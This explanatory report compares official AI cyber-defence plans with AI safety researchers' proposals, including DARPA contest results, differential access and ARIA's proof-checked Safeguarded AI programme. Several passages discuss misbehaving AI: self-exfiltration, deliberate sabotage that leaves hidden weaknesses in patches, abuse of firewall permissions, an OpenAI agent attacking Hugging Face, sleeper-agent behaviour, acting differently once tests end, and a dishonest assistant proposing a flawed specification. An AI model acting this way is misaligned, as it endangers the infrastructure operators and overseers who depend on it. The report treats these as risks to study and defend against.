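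Differences between generations of models probably matter more than differences between current competing models. CISA saw little advantage in the AI products of 2023, but in 2026 it chose a frontier model to read federal source code. The British claim covers only code scanning by models near the frontier. It may not hold for tasks such as attacking a whole simulated network, where AI agents have been improving rapidly.

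### General models, purpose-built systems or a mixture

The strongest evidence for a mixture is that results differed between programming languages in DARPA's final. The table shows four teams' scores for proving that flaws exist.

| Team | Approach to finding flaws | C | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many kinds of fuzzing and language models | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mainly fuzzing, with models in minor roles | 49.1 | 21.1 |
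| Theori | Mainly models, with some fuzzing | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Mainly models, with basic fuzzing | 22.6 | 29.7 |

The teams that relied on models did best in Java, where the ordinary fuzzer had found little. The fuzzing specialists did much better in C. The Java scores allow a more reliable comparison because the organisers released almost all of those flaws early, when most systems were still running. Theori scored low in C partly because its system broke down. Team Atlanta was strong in both languages, even though its system failed on one whole group of Java challenges.

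Combining AI with other methods also makes the results easier to trust. In DARPA's contest, a model could suggest that a function was dangerous, but the team earned points for a proof only if an input made the program misbehave. In the British pipelines, a person did the final checking. Both results are consistent with CISA's conclusion that AI should supplement existing tools, although that conclusion is based on much older products.

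None of the tests reveals much about purpose-built AI. Fuzzers and scanners are specialised, but most are not AI. CISA concentrated on newer products, such as those with language models, and the British teams used frontier models from the start. In DARPA's contest, two teams trained open-source models further, but only one used its adapted model in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that teams had little reason to adapt models, because doing so was expensive and uncertain, and the teams had credits for the best commercial models. They suggest a separate track for open-source models in future contests.

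## How AI safety researchers' lists differ

Researchers who worry mainly about catastrophic risks from AI share governments' interest in using it to find and fix software flaws. Some have a much longer list of uses, which also includes forecasting dangers, checking that rival countries keep their agreements, and helping to make later AI systems safe.

### Lists that start from catastrophe

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is the broadest of these lists. Existential security means safety from events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The research group wanted to identify AI applications that would reduce such risks and that people could speed up. It chose nine, in three groups:

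- **Understanding what is coming:** forecasting, fact-checking, and help with moral and philosophical questions.
- **Reaching agreements:** negotiation, checking that parties keep to a treaty, and inspections that detect dangerous projects without exposing everything else.
- **Dealing with particular risks:** research on making AI safe, information security, and early detection of pandemics.

The groups follow the steps Forethought thinks people must take when they face a new danger: see it coming, agree on a response and carry it out. Forethought calls the choice of priorities a guess.

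Timing is central to the argument. Companies will build profitable tools without encouragement, so extra effort might bring those forward by only a few weeks, but it could bring a neglected tool forward by many months or even years. Even a short gain can matter. If one AI system can repair hospital software from March and another can break into it from May, hospitals have two months to prepare. If the order is reversed, criminals have two months to attack before hospitals can use the repair system.

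Only information security is cyber defence in the usual sense. Forethought wants it mainly so that fewer people can steal powerful models and so that a model can't copy itself out of its developer's computers, which means a power station would benefit only indirectly.

In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith asked a narrower question: how AI could help with the alignment problem, the difficulty of building powerful AI systems that don't act against people's wishes. He sorted the possible uses by the capacity they would strengthen.

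| Capacity | Examples of uses |
|---|---|
| Building more capable AI safely | Alignment research; making the wider world harder for hostile AI to attack |
| Judging how dangerous a system is | Designing and running tests; forecasting |
| Holding back when necessary | Negotiating agreements; monitoring AI chips |

He considers alignment research the most important of these. He expects AI companies' progress to speed up enormously as they use AI to develop stronger AI. If safety research still depends on human labour by then, it will probably fall behind.

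Cybersecurity appears in the first row, as a barrier to "rogue" AI systems that act against their developers. Better security would make it harder for such a system to copy itself elsewhere or take over other people's computers, so a water company's firewall would help against an escaped model as well as against criminals. Carlsmith thinks AI could radically improve security worldwide if it could prove enough code secure. He also notes a drawback, which is that some countries might rely on being able to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project with a cyberattack, and better security would take that option away.

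### Lists for policymakers and developers

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants faster scientific progress as well as protection from AI's risks. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) is a collection of proposals for AI projects in both areas. Seven concern security:

- detecting new pathogens from genetic material
- finding and fixing flaws in open-source code, and helping infrastructure operators install the fixes
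- rewriting vulnerable open-source code in a safer programming language
- protecting AI developers from the most capable state attackers
- testing American models for "sleeper agents", meaning hidden behaviour that appears only in certain conditions
- using AI and mathematics to prove that systems are secure
- building checks into AI hardware, so that developers can show how they use it without revealing secrets.

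For its collection, the think tank IFP looked for things that the United States needs and that nobody will build fast enough by default. The foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, also considers how quickly AI can learn a field, how easily someone can check the results and how fast people can put them to use. IFP thinks cybersecurity does well on all three, so speeding up defence may be enough. Biology is harder because vaccines and air filters take longer to deploy than a fast pandemic takes to spread, so IFP also wants limits on who can use some AI tools in that field.

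The claim about fast deployment applies better to cloud software than to hospitals or power plants. Another proposal in the collection, IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), puts the average time to install critical security updates on hospital equipment at 491 days.

#### Paying for repairs

Operation Patchlight is the closest of these proposals to an official cyber plan, but it is far more expensive. IFP suggested spending $1.4 billion to secure open-source code by the end of 2027, and another $1 billion on grants for AI tools that help infrastructure defenders. It also wanted AI companies to provide at least $1 billion a year in free or cheap AI for five years. By comparison, Gold Eagle has no new money, and Britain has promised £60 million for Cyber Shield.

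The grants would pay for an assistant that works through email and other programs that administrators already use. When a patch clashes with a hospital's other software, the assistant would suggest how to make the two work together and would write the documentation. This could help an administrator who runs a network alone, since resolving such clashes takes time and skill. The administrator would still have to test the result and take machines out of service.

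#### Rewriting old code

IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes removing software flaws without having to find each one. Much old software is written in C or C++, which let a program read or write computer memory in unsafe ways. For example, a program might reserve space for 100 characters but accept 200, and an attacker can sometimes use the overflow to insert commands. About 70 per cent of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code come from memory errors. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors by enforcing strict rules on memory before a program can run.

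A new non-profit would use AI to translate important open-source libraries into Rust, in four steps:

1. Choose libraries that many systems depend on, that have few maintainers, and that have enough tests to check a translation.
2. Have AI models translate the code and improve its structure.
3. Compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's, using tests, fuzzing and expert review.
4. Help maintainers and users switch.

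The goal is to translate 100 million lines of code by 2030 for about $100 million, or $1 a line. IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of flaws. Each memory error removed would then save $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion would mean removing about 74,000 errors, or one in every 1,350 lines. If there are half as many, the savings would halve too. Translating a first batch of libraries would show how common these errors are before a government paid for the rest.

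The proposal has other weaknesses, most of which IFP acknowledges. Attackers could exploit other kinds of flaws or trick staff instead. Tests might miss differences between the old and new code, and few maintainers know Rust. A plant that is slow to install patches would be just as slow to install a rewritten library.

IFP also advised against spending heavily on specialised software around the models, because it expected general models to improve enough to do much of the translation themselves. The organisers of Britain's hackathons, by contrast, found that pipeline design mattered most. The two views can be reconciled, because a department scanning its code this month has to use existing models, while a five-year project can expect better ones.

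By January 2026 Herbie Bradley, who wrote the proposal, had obtained grants to explore founding the non-profit, IFP reported, but these fell far short of the full $100 million.

#### Choosing who gets access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, has focused on who gets powerful models first. Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes differential access as promoting AI among defenders while limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities. The trusted-partner scheme in Executive Order 14409 is similar.

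In its 2025 guidance for AI developers, the institute proposed three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to nearly everyone. They would choose recipients by how securely a defender could use the model and how much society depends on that defender. Four example schemes show how this might work:

| Scheme | Who uses the model |
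|---|---|
| Early access and financial incentives for new infrastructure security products | Many start-ups and established vendors |
| Monitored access to skills such as writing exploits | Many vetted security researchers |
| Rapid experiments in reducing flaws and detecting threats | A small group of especially important defenders |
| Simulated attacks as a service | Only the model's owner or operator, possibly a government |

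The simulated attacks may be the most useful scheme for a small utility, because it would receive a list of weaknesses without having to run the model or protect it from theft. But the list would do little good unless the utility had the staff and money to act on it.

### How the lists changed in 2026

Developers began to put differential access into practice in 2026. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, the think tank's researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt praised Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's access programme but thought they focused too much on access and on finding flaws. A related article in Lawfare made the same criticism, that neither company had a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity where it was most needed.

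Cost is one of the obstacles. According to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They therefore want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models that are good at cyber tasks, as well as to the best models.

The researchers' other recommendations are close to the official plans. Agencies would use AI to find and fix flaws in government-owned software, which Glasswing does not cover. Part of this has started, as CISA was using Mythos to read federal source code by July. The researchers also want to try out AI agents that attack federal networks to expose weaknesses, and later offer such tests to infrastructure operators.

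For plants that can't install a patch, the researchers propose AI systems that recommend other protections. For example, if attackers are exploiting a flaw in a controller that a plant uses only for local control, the system could suggest blocking the controller's outside connection until the next shutdown. National laboratories, AI developers and operators would build and test these systems together. Such systems would suit industrial equipment better than faster patching does, and they would fill a gap in Trump's order.

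In January 2026 the think tank IFP invited proposals for new projects and gave four examples in cyber defence: a highly secure computing cluster for AI, cheap tamper-proof hardware, robots with several layers of protection, and exercises for training models to write mathematical proofs about complex systems. None involves searching existing code for flaws. IFP accepts only projects that markets or governments won't deliver soon enough, so it may have expected companies to search code anyway.

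It also called for AI agents that uncover a model's hidden objectives and others that monitor an untrusted model while it works. Both proposals were closer to Carlsmith's concerns than to those of a typical government cyber agency.

### The lists side by side

The table compares the safety researchers' lists with the main American, British and allied defence plans. It uses "mainly" because most items have at least a weak counterpart on the other side.

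| Where it appears | Use of AI or related measure | Safety researchers | Official plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Finding and fixing software flaws | IFP; Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | Executive Orders 14110 and 14409; Cyber Shield; the EU's action plan |
| Both | Early access to strong models | IFP; IAPS | Executive Order 14409; the EU's planned access criteria |
| Both | Help for small operators | IFP, with large grants | Executive Order 14409, without new money |
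| Both | Protecting AI developers | Forethought; IFP | NSM-25 and NSPM-11 |
| Mainly safety lists | Alignment research done by AI | Forethought; Carlsmith; IFP | Research on controllable AI, but not by AI |
| Mainly safety lists | Proving that software is correct | Carlsmith; IFP | Mostly left to research agencies |
| Mainly safety lists | Forecasting | Forethought; Carlsmith | Electricity demand and equipment faults |
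| Mainly safety lists | Checking agreements about AI | Forethought; Carlsmith; IFP | Not among the defensive uses |
| Mainly official lists | Detecting intruders and sorting alerts | A secondary aim for IFP and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt | Executive Order 14144; the 2026 US strategy; Australian and Canadian plans |
| Mainly official lists | Incident reports and recovery | A brief mention of incident response by IFP | Australia's list of 37 uses |

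IFP proposed more money to help small operators, such as rural hospitals and town water companies, than any of the governments did, even though government agencies deal with these operators every day.

Both sides also want to protect AI developers. The measures in NSM-25 and NSPM-11 rely mostly on people, such as intelligence analysts, whereas Forethought wants AI tools to provide much of the extra security. The two approaches could easily work together. For instance, an intelligence agency could warn a developer about a method of attack, and an AI system could search the developer's network for signs of it.

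The priorities differ most clearly on report writing. Australia's list includes drafting incident updates for executives. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt class report writing as a simpler, assistive task, and want the government to aim to automate harder work. But drafting reports is much safer to hand over to AI, because an executive can ask for a correction before anyone acts on a mistake.

The American government funds some research of the kind safety researchers want. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a research forum that the agency set up with the National Science Foundation and NIST's AI centre. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, writes that the forum covers how to understand what happens inside AI models, control them and make them resist attack. Universities would do the work, whereas Forethought and Carlsmith want AI to do a growing share of it.

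### Mandate and time horizon

Much of the difference comes from each author's powers and responsibilities. CISA can order a civilian agency to install a patch, but it has no power to negotiate a treaty on AI development. An official responsible for hospital networks has little reason to list philosophy among the uses of AI. Forethought has no networks to defend and no legal duties, so it can consider anything that might help.

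Official plans mostly cover the next few weeks to the next few years, whereas Forethought wants people to prepare now for a period when AI does most intellectual work. Many of its tools would be of little use to a water company this winter, but some may take years to develop, and a government that waits for an emergency may have none ready.

This also affects which kind of AI each side expects. Government agencies often recommend small anomaly detectors because these work on today's equipment. The safety researchers are mostly interested in frontier models, although Forethought also recommends building datasets and specialised software around them. It accepts that the next model may make this work obsolete, but considers it worthwhile if it gives people a better tool during a few critical months.

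### When the defending AI could be the danger

The lists differ most on who might attack. Official plans mostly assume that the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a malicious insider, and that defensive AI fails by accident or because someone has manipulated it. When Pentagon officials worried that Claude might contain a backdoor or change its behaviour, they suspected Anthropic. Carlsmith and other safety researchers also ask whether the model might work against its users for reasons of its own.

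Carlsmith discusses three serious objections to relying on AI for safety work. Each also applies to cyber defence, for example if a country lets one AI system repair software and manage firewalls in 500 hospitals.

- **Its work may be hard to judge.** Engineers may not be able to tell a good repair from a poor one.
- **It may sabotage the work.** A system that wanted more power could do most repairs well and deliberately leave a few weaknesses that it could use later.
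- **It may gain dangerous options.** Permission to change 500 firewalls would let it protect the hospitals, but also cut them off or open them to attack.

The usual official safeguards help with some of this. Australia's rule that software may act alone only when the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible would limit how the system could change a firewall, by mistake or on purpose. The rule works less well for a hidden flaw in a patch, because nobody reverses a change that appears to be fine. In the tests after DARPA's contest, some faulty patches passed every automatic check. Those flaws were accidental as far as anyone knows, and a deliberate one could be harder to spot.

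Using a different developer's model to review the patches would help, although both models could miss the same flaws. A stronger check would be to plant known flaws in some of the code and see whether the system fixes them. If it misses flaws that it can find in other tests, officials should find out why before extending its permissions.

Carlsmith is concerned with what more capable systems might do. None of this means that current models are secretly sabotaging hospital software. However, the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face means that the risk of AI acting outside its instructions is no longer only theoretical.

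#### Can people use AI before they can fully trust it?

Carlsmith hopes there will be a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but not capable enough to take control from people. Better cyber defence, which AI could help to produce, might make this period last longer by restricting what a hostile AI system could do.

He doesn't assume that such a period will come. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or progress might be so fast that the safe period is short. Carlsmith looked more closely at holding AI back in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He disclosed there that he works at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in AI development, though he was writing only for himself.

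Some researchers reject the whole approach. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes in his 2025 essay, think people need to solve alignment before they can safely get help from advanced AI. In early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, went further and thought people should first find ways to increase human intelligence.

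These objections are strong against using AI to design its own successor, where a mistake could be hard to detect and impossible to correct, but weaker against many cyber tasks. For example, if a model finds an input that crashes a mail server, an engineer can rerun that input without having to trust the model. The objections become stronger again when the same model is allowed to change thousands of live systems, because people can no longer check each action before it takes effect.

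### The case for the official lists

Officials can defend their shorter lists by pointing out that attacks on infrastructure are happening now and that many succeed for simple reasons, such as default passwords on devices in American water systems. Changing those passwords would have been a better use of a small utility's time than preparing for a rogue AI system, and would also have made an attack by such a system slightly harder.

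Accountability is another reason. If a government tool disconnects a hospital by mistake, a minister has to explain it and auditors can look for the cause. GAO could ask CISA how often its privacy filter made false detections. It would be much harder to audit a claim that a forecasting system had lowered the chance of a catastrophe in 2035 from 3 to 2 per cent, because nobody would know whether either figure was right.

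IFP gives officials some support. In its foreword, IFP dismisses many proposals for managing AI as badly targeted or lacking in ambition. It has also criticised safety researchers for paying too little attention to what happens once dangerous AI capabilities spread widely. An agency that shortens the time between finding a flaw and patching it helps when that happens, whatever happens to AI in the longer term.

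Cyber agencies can also leave some subjects to other bodies, so a cyber plan that omits alignment research doesn't show that the government has ignored it. Britain, for example, funds its AI Security Institute separately to study AI risks. In the United States, a National Academies consultation on AI and cyber defence covers both measures against near-term risks and research for long-term security.

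This division of work makes less sense once a cyber agency wants AI agents to run important systems, because the security of those systems then depends partly on whether the agents follow instructions. The NCSC seems to accept this in principle, since reliable and explainable AI comes first among Cyber Shield's six functions. It would need help from alignment researchers to define "reliable", particularly if an agent could behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

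### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI itself, but it now works on cybersecurity. The programme has a budget of £59 million, almost the same as Cyber Shield's, and is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out the underlying design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

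- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which issues a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

ARIA planned to use this approach to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) lists balancing electricity grids as one possible application.

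#### How a proof-checked controller works

Suppose, for example, that an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank, and the level must never fall below 2.5 metres. Engineers know that customers lower the level by at most 2 centimetres a minute, and that the pump at full power raises it by 3. They let the AI choose the pump's speed while the level is at 3 metres or more, so that it can, for instance, use cheaper electricity at night. Below 3 metres, the controller must run the pump at full power.

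If *h* is the level in metres, *u* is the water the pump adds and *d* is the water customers use, the level one minute later is *h* + *u* − *d*. The proof has two cases:

1. If *h* is at least 3, the worst the AI can do is leave the pump off. The next level is at least 3 − 0.02, or 2.98.
2. If *h* is between 2.98 and 3, the pump adds 0.03 and customers use at most 0.02. The level rises by at least 0.01.

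A tank that starts at 2.98 metres or more is therefore still at or above that level after one minute, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. The two cases cover every pattern of demand within the limit and every choice the AI might make, which no amount of testing could do.

A controller for a power grid would have far more inputs, and might be a neural network whose workings no engineer fully understands. Finding a proof by hand could be hopeless. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, proposes that AI systems search for a "certificate", a mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property engineers want. A small, trusted program then checks it. People don't have to trust the AI that found the certificate, because the checker will reject one that is wrong.

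The guarantee depends on the world model. If a main bursts and the level falls by 10 centimetres a minute, the proof above no longer applies to the real tank. Ammann therefore describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor would detect that water was leaving faster than the model allowed. The backup controller might then close the valve to the damaged district, if engineers had included this case in their proof.

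This could eventually give industrial plants the advance evidence of safety they need, without anyone having to explain how the neural network reaches each decision. Plants would still need the manual fallback that the allied agencies recommend, because sensors fail and engineers leave things out of their models.

#### The turn to cybersecurity

ARIA changed the programme because of progress in frontier models. It had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI that could use its mathematical tools. In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, it cancelled the competition for the money, which went to the tools instead. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general models to have many of the necessary skills soon anyway.

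ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for AI in physical systems such as energy and supply chains. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to faster progress than expected, which disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI that can't be kept behind gatekeepers.

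Cybersecurity comes first because the need is urgent and there is already some evidence that the method works. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, engineers built software with proofs of important security properties and installed it on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. Parts of the software withstood sustained attacks by a red team. But this approach took a lot of skilled work, and the amount grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA hopes that AI can do much of that work.

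Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between infrastructure sites. Many connections in power grids and water systems used to run over dedicated wires but now run over the internet. Such a firewall could be especially useful for old controllers that no vendor will patch, because a plant could put it in front of them without changing them. It wouldn't stop someone who logged in with a stolen password that the firewall accepted.

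People would also have to write the specification correctly. If it says that only approved computers may connect, and the list of approved computers includes one that a former contractor still controls, the plant will be exposed even though the proof holds. Ammann expects people to focus their checking on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proofs. A dishonest AI assistant could do the most harm here, for example by suggesting a specification that leaves out an unusual route into the network. She acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI still depend on how reliable and aligned the models are.

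ARIA began the new phase with *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May. It offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "blue team" building verified security software, and £2 million to £3 million to a red team that would attack it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Funding both is sensible, because a red team can find assumptions that a proof left out.

Energy, transport and water systems remain on the list of possible later applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and the most recent deadline for blue-team proposals was 31 October 2026, so teams from that round will have about a year. They may well produce a verified component that infrastructure operators can test, but a proof-checked AI controller running part of a national grid will probably have to wait for another programme.
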